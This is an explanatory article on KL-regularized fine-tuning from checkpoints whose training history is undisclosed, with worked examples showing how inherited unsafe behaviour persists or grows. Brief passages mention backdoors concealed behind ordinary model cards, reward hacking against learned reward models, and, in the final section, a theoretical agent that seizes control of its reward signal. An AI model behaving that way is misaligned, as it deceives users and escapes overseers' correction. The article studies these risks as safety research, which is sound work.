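# KL-Regularized Fine-Tuning from Models with an Unknown Training History

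## What is an anchor model, and what can be unknown about its past?

KL-regularized fine-tuning trains an existing language model further while penalizing it for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. The developer starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, and keeps one copy frozen as the anchor. A second copy learns from new data or from a reward, and the training objective subtracts a penalty that grows as this copy's behaviour departs from the anchor's. Research papers call the anchor the "reference model" or "reference policy" and the copy in training the "policy", a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives every possible action a probability. Here the actions are responses to a prompt.

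OpenAI's researchers made their own anchor for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in the preceding training step. Many developers now download an anchor instead. Lambert (2026) observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a substantial amount of fine-tuning starts from "Instruct" or "Thinking" models, which other teams have already trained extensively. That training is often only partly documented.

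### What a checkpoint may have been through

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of mostly web text. After pretraining alone, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, for example, it may produce more quiz questions. All later training is called post-training, and it uses a few main methods.

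Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on these pairs, without a reward model. Its loss compares the policy's probabilities with those of a fixed reference, so DPO has an anchor even without a separate penalty. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one, often by averaging.

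Released models have usually been through several of these methods. The InstructGPT recipe was SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, followed by training a reward model and then reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and a short run of RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's training alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning. Its developers trained a base model on reasoning examples sampled from an earlier reinforcement learning run, then ran large-scale RLVR. They used the resulting model to generate about 800,000 new SFT examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning on mixed rewards. More recent recipes train several specialist models and distil them into one. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

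These histories involve more than one company. Most of the Tülu 3 examples are synthetic, generated by models that include OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A model trained on them picks up some of the behaviour of both. The finished checkpoint is a single set of weights, which doesn't show what each training stage contributed.

### The KL penalty

The charge for leaving the anchor is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes y, it is

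KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, which a prompt with only two possible responses is enough to show. Suppose the anchor refuses a request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, while the policy does each half the time. Then

KL(policy ‖ anchor) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511

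KL(anchor ‖ policy) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368

The gap widens as the anchor grows more one-sided. If the anchor refuses 99 times in 100 and the policy stays at one half, the two figures become 1.61 and 0.64. The usual penalty puts the policy first, an order textbooks call the reverse KL. This penalty is large where the policy gives substantial probability to something the anchor almost never does.

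A real model has far too many possible responses to sum over. In practice the developer samples responses from the policy, works out the log-probability that policy and anchor each give to them, and averages the difference. The full objective, with x for the prompt, y for the response and r for the reward, is

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(policy ‖ anchor)

where β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. In the two-response example, suppose the reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. Going from the anchor's behaviour to an even split raises the expected reward by 0.4. At β = 0.1 the move costs about 0.05 and is well worth making. At β = 1 it costs 0.51, more than it earns. The policy that maximizes the objective is the anchor's own distribution, reweighted by reward.

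Developers give three main reasons for the penalty. One is stability: Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, write that it limits the size of updates and keeps exploration close to "known good policies". (They also replace the anchor periodically during training, so that the policy can travel further than one fixed anchor would permit.)

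The KL penalty also protects against errors in the reward. A reward model only approximates what people want, and optimizing a policy hard against it will exploit its errors. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. A stronger KL penalty reduces this over-optimization but slows training.

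The last reason is forgetting, the loss of older abilities while a model learns a new task. The evidence here is suggestive but indirect. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured only on the new task's prompts, closely predicted the drop in performance on older tasks (R² = 0.96). But this divergence can be small even without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning without one still tends to cause less forgetting than SFT, apparently because the model trains on its own outputs. We can therefore learn little from the correlation alone about how much the penalty adds.

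All of this assumes that the anchor is worth staying near. A team that has trained and tested its own anchor can fairly call it "known good". With a checkpoint from elsewhere, the developer may have to trust other people's claims that it has been tested and is good.

### Four kinds of missing history

A model's lineage is the chain of parent checkpoints and training stages that produced it. The account of a lineage can have four kinds of gaps, which affect the developer in quite different ways.

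In the simplest case, the developer does not disclose the parent model from which the anchor was trained. Cursor, for example, launched its coding model Composer 2 without saying that it had started from another company's open model. A developer who anchors to such a checkpoint cannot look up the parent's documentation or any safety tests others have run on it.

More often, the publisher names the parent model in the model card (the documentation released with a model) but leaves out what was done next. The later steps may include SFT, preference training, a merge or all three. Some of them can be guessed from the model's behaviour, since a model that answers in a chat format has presumably been trained on instruction data at some point. Their order and extent are harder to guess. According to Lambert, the developers of the most complex recent models have not released full details of their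 training.

A third gap remains when the training stages are public but their contents are not. Someone who knows only that a model went through "SFT and RLHF" cannot tell which harmful requests the examples covered, how often the target response was a refusal, or which responses the reward model scored highly. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how models learn to refuse, tested several official instruction-tuned models and found that their refusal behaviour varied widely. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests. The researchers could not explain the differences because the companies had not disclosed their alignment data or training pipelines, and based their main analysis on base models instead. Pretraining has the same problem. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) points out that access to a model's weights does not include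 access to its training data, and that a description of its instruction tuning cannot replace a description of its pretraining.

Finally, the published account may be wrong, either by mistake or on purpose. Web crawls now contain a great deal of chatbot output, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training on the outputs of other language models cannot be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama or Mistral. A developer could sincerely describe such a model as free of distillation and be mistaken. Someone who has trained in a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, has a reason to hide it by publishing an ordinary-looking model card. A false entry is worse for later developers than a missing one, because a careful reader can notice a gap in the card, but only tests on the weights themselves might expose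 a false entry.

Gaps in what is known about a model's training also carry over to models fine-tuned from it. A team can document its own fine-tuning perfectly and still know only what the parent model's publisher chose to reveal about earlier training.

### Checkpoints that carry the label "base"

One sensible response is to start from a base model instead of a post-trained one. Lambert recommends this for developers who want to remove excessive refusals, since post-trained models can be much harder to change. It would also settle most questions about lineage if base models had seen only ordinary text, but increasingly they have seen other kinds of data too.

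The problem is mid-training, a shorter run on selected data near the end of pretraining. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models, gives the standard definitions, in which a base model has had pretraining but no post-training, and mid-training counts as part of pretraining. The label "base model" therefore describes which stages a model has been through but does not restrict the data used in them.

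The best-documented example is Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists every source in its mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens. About 1.1% is instruction data from Tülu 3, which the institute had assembled for SFT. Another 5% comes from Flan, an older instruction dataset. About 8% is reasoning traces, many of them generated by other companies' models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini and QwQ. Roughly one token in seven was therefore the kind of data associated with post-training, but the resulting checkpoint is still called Olmo 3 Base. The team also merged two separate mid-training runs for the 32B version.

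In the developers' comparison, which held the total number of tokens fixed, the mix with instruction and reasoning data scored higher on every group of base-model benchmarks, with mathematics rising from 43.1 to 48.7. The developers also removed the special markers that separate chat turns. In a small trial with the markers left in, the model kept emitting them in its answers, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 49 to zero because the grading software could no longer read the output. Removing the markers avoided this problem, but it also means that a later user who searched the model's output for them, as an obvious sign of instruction data, would probably find none.

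AMD has since used the same data. Its *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training three variants of a model on Olmo 3's mix, changing only some science and reasoning subsets, and then averaging the three. Text that GPT-4o and Llama wrote for the Tülu 3 collection thus reached AMD's mid-trained checkpoint through Olmo 3's pretraining data. We can trace this only because AMD and Olmo 3's developer both published their recipes.

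Arcee, an American company, has been unusually direct about the practice. Its *Trinity Large*, the post announcing its 400-billion-parameter model, states that most "base" releases have some instruction data in them. Arcee therefore released two pretraining checkpoints, Trinity-Large-Base from the end of the full 17-trillion-token run and TrueBase from the 10-trillion mark, before any instruction data. The card for Arcee's *Trinity-Large-Base* places that checkpoint before any instruction *tuning*, but describes only TrueBase as having no instruction *data*. Both statements can be true, because pretraining data can include instruction data, though a hurried reader would take the absence of tuning to imply the absence of such data. Even TrueBase was very likely trained on some text generated by other models, because Arcee's supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the dataset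 and the two later phases of the run hold only 7 trillion tokens between them.

Other model cards are less explicit. Qwen, Alibaba's model group, describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as "pre-trained only" and adds that it trained the model's chat control tokens to make later fine-tuning with the official chat format more efficient. Those tokens are used only in conversations, so the training data presumably included some conversational text. Qwen does not say in the card how much of this text there was or whether it contained refusals.

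The question matters in practice for safety. *SafeEvo* (2026) tested models that it describes as pretrained only and found that they refused between 15% and 48% of harmful requests. They might have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts on the web or from instruction data that somebody added on purpose, and the refusal rate alone doesn't show which. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) deliberately added safety data during mid-training and obtained base models that were safer before any post-training and remained safer after SFT on purely general data. Two checkpoints labeled "base" could therefore respond to a dangerous request in considerably different ways.

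The KL penalty depends on the anchor's probabilities, but not on where they came from or whether anyone intended them. A policy that refuses a dangerous request half the time is 0.511 nats from an anchor that refuses it nine times in ten, and the same distance from an anchor that complies nine times in ten. The penalty is therefore the same whether fine-tuning has weakened a safeguard or begun to build one. Raising β holds the policy more tightly to whatever the anchor does, including behaviour that nobody recorded.

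## What does a KL penalty keep from the anchor, and what does it let change?

For any anchor, reward and β, only one policy maximizes the penalized objective, and its exact form follows from a few lines of algebra. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop short of it, so it still shows what the penalty can preserve.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt. Let a(y) be the anchor's probability of giving response y, π(y) the policy's probability and r(y) the reward. The developer wants to maximize

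Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / a(y) )

while keeping the sum of the probabilities at one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses the standard method for such a constraint, a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

r(y) − β [ ln( π(y) / a(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

which rearranges to

ln π(y) = ln a(y) + r(y)/β + constant

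The constant is the same for every response. Taking exponentials, and scaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the optimum:

π*(y) = a(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ a(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

The optimal policy π* gives each response a probability proportional to its anchor probability times exp(reward/β). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy π falls short of the best score by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). This gap is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the optimum is unique. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning had derived it by 2010, and researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

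Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = a(y₁) / a(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential of their scaled reward difference equals one, so the optimal policy keeps the anchor's odds between them. Suppose the reward for a mathematics problem depends only on the final number, and nine in ten of the anchor's correct solutions are polite. Nine in ten of the optimal policy's correct solutions will then be polite too. The same would hold for rudeness if nine in ten of the anchor's correct solutions were rude.

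Those odds change only if the responses receive different rewards. Making a flaw ten times less likely relative to its alternative requires a reward difference of β ln 10, which is 0.23 at β = 0.1 and 1.15 at β = 0.5. A stronger penalty therefore makes an inherited flaw harder to remove, and a developer who doesn't know about the flaw is unlikely to write a reward that targets it.

If the anchor gives a response probability a(y) = 0, that probability stays at zero whatever the reward. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, and β limits how much the probability of a very unlikely response can grow. With a reward of 1, it can grow at most about sevenfold at β = 0.5 and about 70 billion times at β = 0.04. Even then, the policy has to produce the response during training before the reward can affect it, which may never happen.

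The formula also applies to the anchor's own past. If an earlier developer made the anchor from a checkpoint b, using a reward r₀ and a penalty weight β₀, and reached the optimum, the new policy is proportional to

b(y) · exp( r₀(y)/β₀ + r(y)/β )

Every earlier reward remains in the exponent of the final policy. Two rounds with the same reward and the same β give the same policy as one round from the original checkpoint with half the β. A published β only sets the strength of the KL penalty relative to the immediate parent, so someone who doesn't know the earlier stages cannot work out how far the model has moved from the original checkpoint.

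### Two anchors that look the same

Suppose a coding assistant earns a reward of 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The tests do not check for security holes, and we call a program with one unsafe. Two possible anchors are each correct 40% of the time and unsafe 25% of the time. With β = 0.5, the weight on a correct response is exp(2) ≈ 7.39, and Z is about 3.56 for both anchors. Fine-tuning therefore multiplies the probability of every correct response by 2.08 and that of every wrong response by 0.28.

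| Response | Anchor one | Trained from anchor one | Anchor two | Trained from anchor two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, safe | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Correct, unsafe | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Wrong, safe | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Wrong, unsafe | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All unsafe | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 83% in both runs, and both policies end about 0.39 nats from their anchors. But the unsafe share stays at 25% in one run and rises to 43% in the other.

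A decomposition in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the two divergences agree. It splits a KL divergence into one term for the change in how often the model is correct, one for changes in the relative probabilities of the correct responses, and one for changes in the relative probabilities of the wrong ones. The paper does this for the KL divergence with the anchor first, but the same split works with the policy first. At the optimum, the relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so all 0.39 nats come from the rise in accuracy. A developer who watched only the reward and the KL divergence could not tell the runs apart.

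A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from the anchor, but not in which direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore proposes instead suppressing updates where the reward model is unreliable. In summarization experiments with a small model, true quality peaked higher with this method than with a raised β, and the peak came at a moderate distance from the anchor.

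The two anchors differ in how correctness and safety are correlated. In anchor one, a quarter of responses are unsafe whether or not they are correct. In anchor two, half of the correct responses are unsafe but only one in twelve of the wrong ones. Evaluations that report accuracy and the unsafe rate separately would give both anchors the same scores, and those scores are compatible with a wide range of unsafe rates after this training. For an anchor that is 40% correct and 25% unsafe, the rate could end up anywhere from 7%, if all the anchor's unsafe responses were wrong, to 52%, if they were all correct.

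Earlier training could easily produce such a correlation. SFT on working but insecure programs would tie correctness to security holes. Training a model to refuse could have a similar effect, because a refusal is safe but passes no tests. A later developer with a record of the anchor's training data would have a reason to look for these patterns.

A larger β keeps the unsafe share lower only by limiting how much the model learns. Starting from anchor two with β = 1, 35% of responses are unsafe, but accuracy is only 64%. With β = 0.1, accuracy is almost perfect, but half of all responses are unsafe, the same share as among the anchor's correct responses.

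Suppose a second developer downloads the policy trained from anchor two and repeats the procedure with the same reward and β = 0.5. Accuracy rises from 83% to 97% and the unsafe share from 43% to 49%. The second developer can truthfully report a divergence of 0.10 nats from the downloaded policy, although the model is now 0.78 nats from anchor two and almost twice as likely as anchor two to write an unsafe program.

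### What the safety-drift theorems guarantee

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, apply the closed-form optimum to safety in RLVR. They treat generation as two stages, in which the model picks a "token path" (a general pattern for the response) and then produces the individual tokens. Their first assumption is that, for a given prompt, training does not change the probability that a path r succeeds, g(r), or the probability that it is safe, s(r). Training can then alter safety only by changing how often the model takes each path.

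Write w(r) = exp( g(r)/β ) for the weight that the optimum gives to a path. Their main theorem bounds the change in the average safety score:

| E*[s] − Eₐ[s] | ≤ | Covₐ(s, w) | / Eₐ[w]

Here E* is an average over the optimal policy's paths, and Eₐ is an average over the anchor's. The covariance Covₐ(s, w) is positive when the anchor's safer paths tend to be more successful, and negative when they tend to fail.

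The proof in the paper's appendix gives something stronger than a bound. By the closed form, the average safety score at the optimum is Eₐ[s·w] / Eₐ[w]. The definition of covariance lets us replace Eₐ[s·w] with Eₐ[s]·Eₐ[w] + Covₐ(s, w). Dividing through by Eₐ[w] leaves

E*[s] − Eₐ[s] = Covₐ(s, w) / Eₐ[w]

So the expression gives the exact change at the optimum, including its sign. For anchor two, the covariance is −0.639 and Eₐ[w] is 3.556, so the safe share falls by 18 percentage points, from 75% to 57%. For anchor one, the covariance is zero and the safe share does not change. A positive covariance would make the model safer, even though the reward does not measure safety.

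Cho and colleagues then prove that if success and safety are statistically independent, RLVR leaves the average safety score unchanged. They argue that a well-designed verifiable reward produces this independence, for example one that is zero outside the target task. But independence depends on the anchor as well as the reward. The two coding anchors receive the same reward, and only anchor one meets the condition.

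Anyone who has the anchor's weights can check this to some extent. A developer can sample responses to the training prompts, run the usual test for correctness, have a judge label each response as safe or unsafe, and count the responses in each of the four combinations. This would distinguish anchor one from anchor two in an afternoon, with no knowledge of their histories.

The check is weakest for rare behaviour. An anchor might solve a problem only 0.2% of the time, with half of those solutions unsafe and every failed attempt safe. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would raise the unsafe share of responses from 0.1% to 49%. A developer who sampled 500 responses from the anchor before fine-tuning would have a 61% chance of seeing no unsafe ones.

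A common practice happens to limit this problem. Lambert reports that many teams train only on problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time, because the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the anchor's success rate is p, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 1/p. On problems the anchor solves at least 20% of the time, unsafe responses that make up 0.1% of the anchor's output could therefore grow to at most 0.5%.

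The choice of judge also matters, because a judge can label only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to define. A documented history helps most here, since someone who knew that the anchor had learned from another model's code could look for that model's known weaknesses. And the theorems apply to each prompt separately, so a check on the training prompts doesn't show what happens on harmful requests that never appear in training.

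For cases where independence fails, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case bound. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each path's probability:

χ²(π* ‖ a) = Eₐ[ ( π*/a − 1 )² ]

Because a safety score lies between 0 and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its change to the square root of χ². This bound is too loose to be of much use. Both coding anchors give χ² ≈ 0.775, so the safety score may change by up to 0.88. Subtracting the average safety score before applying the inequality tightens the bound to 0.38 for both anchors, but the true changes are zero and 0.18. Like the KL divergence, χ² does not depend on which responses were safe.

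At the penalty weights used in practice, even that protection disappears. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter one. With β this small, and paths that either always succeed or always fail, the bound exceeds 1, the most a safety score can change, on every prompt where the anchor succeeds less than half the time.

A small β also magnifies small differences in success. At β = 0.001, a path that succeeds one percentage point more often than another gains a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, in relative probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this. It groups responses into "strategies", sets that training updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. Once the reward gap between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to β, the optimum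 under a fixed KL penalty puts nearly all its probability on the best one. The model's safety would then depend on how safe that strategy is.

Cho and colleagues found little change in harmfulness after RLVR, but the KL penalty seems unlikely to be the main reason. They also used early stopping, which can keep a model near its anchor whatever the value of β.

### Forward and reverse penalties

Unlike the usual reverse KL, the forward KL puts the anchor first: KL(anchor ‖ policy). For this version *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum

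π(y) = a(y) · β / ( λ − r(y) )

where λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The anchor's probability again gets multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward, so responses with equal rewards still keep their relative odds. In the coding example with β = 0.5, a forward penalty leaves anchor one's unsafe share at 25% and raises anchor two's to 40%, with accuracy at 76% in both cases. Changing the direction of the penalty does not remove the problem.

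The direction of the KL penalty affects what happens to behaviour that the reward disfavours. Suppose a policy cuts one of the anchor's habits from 5% of responses to 0.01%. The reverse KL is then 0.05 nats, and it would be barely higher if the policy dropped the habit altogether. The forward KL is 0.26 nats, and it grows without limit as the habit's probability approaches zero. At β = 0.05, the best policy gives a wrong answer to the coding problem about three times in a billion under a reverse penalty and about 3% of the time under a forward penalty. A forward penalty therefore preserves unrewarded habits much longer, whether they are security holes or useful warnings.

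Reverse and forward KL also differ on responses that the anchor never gives. The reverse KL is infinite if the policy gives any of them, while the forward KL penalizes only taking probability away from the anchor's responses. If the anchor always fails and a response it never gives would earn a reward of 1, the forward optimum at β = 0.5 gives that response half the probability. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two penalties on mathematics with a small Qwen model and found that the reverse one worked better, probably because the forward one kept the model's answers more varied than was useful.

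A training report may not be enough to tell which penalty a developer actually applied. Many reasoning models use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. GRPO estimates its penalty from sampled tokens as q − 1 − ln q, known as the k3 estimator, where q is the anchor's probability of a token divided by the policy's. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this equals the reverse KL. But the training software differentiates the sampled value while treating the token as fixed, and *EMA Policy Gradient* shows that the resulting update is, on average, the one for the forward KL. The simpler estimate −ln q also averages to the reverse KL, but differentiating it in this way gives updates that average to zero, so it exerts no steady pull towards the anchor.

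### Own samples, fixed data and DPO

A KL penalty can restrain only behavior that appears in its samples. When the samples come from the current policy, the penalty starts to penalize a new habit as soon as the policy shows it, if the anchor would rarely have done the same. GRPO often reuses samples from a slightly older version of the policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO's KL term then lacks an importance weight, the factor that corrects for the difference between the two versions, so the update no longer matches the stated objective.

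Other methods compute the penalty on a fixed set of responses. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes one such method, CoKL. Before training, the anchor answers a set of prompts and a checker keeps the correct answers. The penalty then preserves the relative odds among correct answers but does not constrain wrong answers or overall accuracy. The paper proves that if the anchor is imperfect, the optimal policy under an ordinary KL penalty is never fully accurate. CoKL's optimal policy is fully accurate, but in the coding example 25% of its answers would be unsafe with anchor one and 50% with anchor two, because the checker tests only for correctness.

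DPO also learns from fixed data, and its anchor comes directly from the closed-form optimum. Lambert sets out the derivation. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / a(y) ) + β ln Z

A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that people prefer response c to response d equal to σ( r(c) − r(d) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The subtraction cancels Z, which nobody could compute for a real language model. What remains depends only on the two models' probabilities, and DPO minimizes

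−ln σ( β ln( π(c)/a(c) ) − β ln( π(d)/a(d) ) )

for each pair in which people chose c and rejected d. The anchor appears in both fractions.

The DPO loss measures changes relative to the anchor. The policy and the anchor are identical at the start of training, so every pair has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the anchor already favours the chosen response a hundred to one or favours the rejected one. If the anchor has already learned these preferences in an undocumented earlier round, DPO applies them a second time, and the two rounds add up in the exponent as before. This could happen quite often, since Lambert names Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the many released models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

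The DPO loss also does not depend on where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose an anchor gives the chosen response a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.10. One policy changes these to 0.40 and 0.02, and another changes them to 0.02 and 0.001. Both policies increase the ratio of chosen to rejected tenfold, so their DPO loss is identical. But the second policy has moved 0.279 of its probability to responses that are not in the data, and some of those could be unsafe. A penalty computed on the policy's own samples would increase with this shift if the anchor rarely gave those responses.

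### Training with β set to zero

Several recent recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty. Lambert lists Magistral, Open Reasoner Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN, and gives two reasons. First, training runs are now longer, so the policy needs room to move far from its starting point. Second, a check on a mathematical answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to protect against errors in the reward.

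A small experiment shows that the penalty can hinder useful changes. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to stop treating numbers as shorter than they were. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice kept falling back towards its original level. The researchers got better results by weakening the penalty wherever the anchor was uncertain. They note that this does not deal with an overconfident anchor. If earlier training had made the anchor confident in a flawed behaviour, the full penalty would therefore still protect that behaviour.

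On larger models, removing an already small penalty seems to improve accuracy only modestly. *AGPO* (2026) compared three values of β on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, was 28.5% at β = 0.001, 29.2% at 0.0005 and 30.1% at zero. But without the penalty, performance declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

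*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a more dramatic failure, in which GRPO's error rate rose during training when the KL term was removed. That term penalized distance from a recent snapshot of the policy, because the models were trained from scratch and had no anchor. The result is therefore evidence that a KL term can stabilize training, but it is little evidence about what an anchor preserves. An anchor doesn't guarantee stability either, since GRPO runs with a fixed KL penalty also eventually collapsed in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

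A developer who removes the KL penalty certainly loses the rule that equally rewarded responses keep their relative odds from the anchor. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the anchor's distribution restricted to correct answers. At exactly zero, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however it divides its probability among the correct answers, and the details of the training process determine which one emerges.

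Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out which way the process leans. They consider a simple policy with one adjustable score per response. Let A(y) be the advantage of a response, its reward minus the current average reward. Without a penalty, the odds between responses i and j change over time according to

d/dt ln( π(i)/π(j) ) = π(i) A(i) − π(j) A(j)

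If both responses are correct, their advantages are equal and positive, and whichever is already more likely pulls further ahead. The authors conclude that the policy must end up with a single outcome. It moves there more slowly as wrong answers become rare, because the advantages shrink. Applied to anchor one, with its wrong answers merged into a single response, the equation gives odds of safe to unsafe among correct answers that rise from 3 to 1 at the start to about 6 to 1 when accuracy reaches 83%. With a KL penalty, the odds would have returned to 3 to 1 by the optimum.

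In this case, removing the penalty makes the model safer. A model trained from an anchor whose correct answers were mostly unsafe would become less safe by the same mechanism. With anchor two, where safe and unsafe correct answers are equally likely at the start, chance differences in the early samples would decide which kind came to dominate. The final policy could write secure programs almost every time or almost never, and would earn the same reward either way.

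## Does staying close to the anchor keep a model safe?

At best, a KL penalty produces a policy that behaves much like its anchor. How safe that policy is depends on how closely the anchor's behaviour matches behaviour that people have reason to trust. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that a policy can stay close to an anchor trained by imitation and still do things that the people the anchor imitates would never do.

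### Why two small divergences guarantee nothing

An anchor made by pretraining or SFT imitates the demonstrator, meaning whoever wrote its training examples. Imitation training reduces KL(demonstrator ‖ anchor), which is large if the anchor rarely does something the demonstrator often does, but barely rises if the anchor gives a small probability to something the demonstrator never does. KL-regularized fine-tuning then limits a different quantity, KL(policy ‖ anchor).

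A policy can be close to the anchor in KL divergence, and the anchor close to the demonstrator, while the policy is far from the demonstrator, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues prove this in two lines. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the demonstrator never takes the harmful one. The anchor takes it 1% of the time, and the policy is an exact copy of the anchor. Then KL(demonstrator ‖ anchor) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, and KL(policy ‖ anchor) is zero. But KL(policy ‖ demonstrator) is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action that the demonstrator never takes. The same proof works with any positive probability in place of 1%, so putting tighter limits on the first two divergences doesn't help.

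An infinite divergence is less serious here than it sounds, since a 1% rate of some harmful action might be tolerable. But training on a reward can raise that rate without moving the policy far from the anchor. A policy that takes the harmful action 20% of the time is only 0.43 nats from this anchor, and one that always takes it is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, away.

### What an optimizer can do in a new situation

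The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized anchor, a Bayesian imitator that combines every computable model of how the demonstrator might choose actions. Each model has a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its program in bits, so simpler models count for more. The imitator updates these weights as it observes the demonstrator. No real computer can run this scheme, called Solomonoff induction, but theorists use it as a standard for careful and open-minded prediction.

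Now suppose that something happens for the first time, an event E. Every model in the imitator's collection has a twin that behaves identically until E and then switches to pursuing the reward. The twin needs a slightly longer program. The extra length in bits is at most

Δ = K(reward) + K(E) + K(target) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The first term covers the reward function and the second covers recognizing the event. The third covers a number that combines the level of reward to aim for with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d is small and pays for a search routine.

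Each twin made the same predictions as its original until E occurred, so no earlier observation can have lowered its weight relative to the original's. Together the twins have at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. A policy that follows their plan therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ · ln 2 nats in total, however long it follows the plan. If the plan takes 30 extra bits to specify, this bound is about 21 nats.

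The amount of training data does not appear in this bound. More demonstrations help only by including more of the simple events, so that the simplest event yet to occur takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the KL limit that would keep such a policy safe hardly rises as the data grow. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

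This matters only if a very high reward is a bad sign. The paper assumes that it often is, because designers seldom write down exactly what they want, and because a sufficiently capable agent might get the highest reward by taking control of the reward signal. The theorem is much less worrying for someone whose reward is nearly perfect.

Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. A KL limit at least prevents the model from taking actions to which the anchor gives zero probability.

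### The silent teacher

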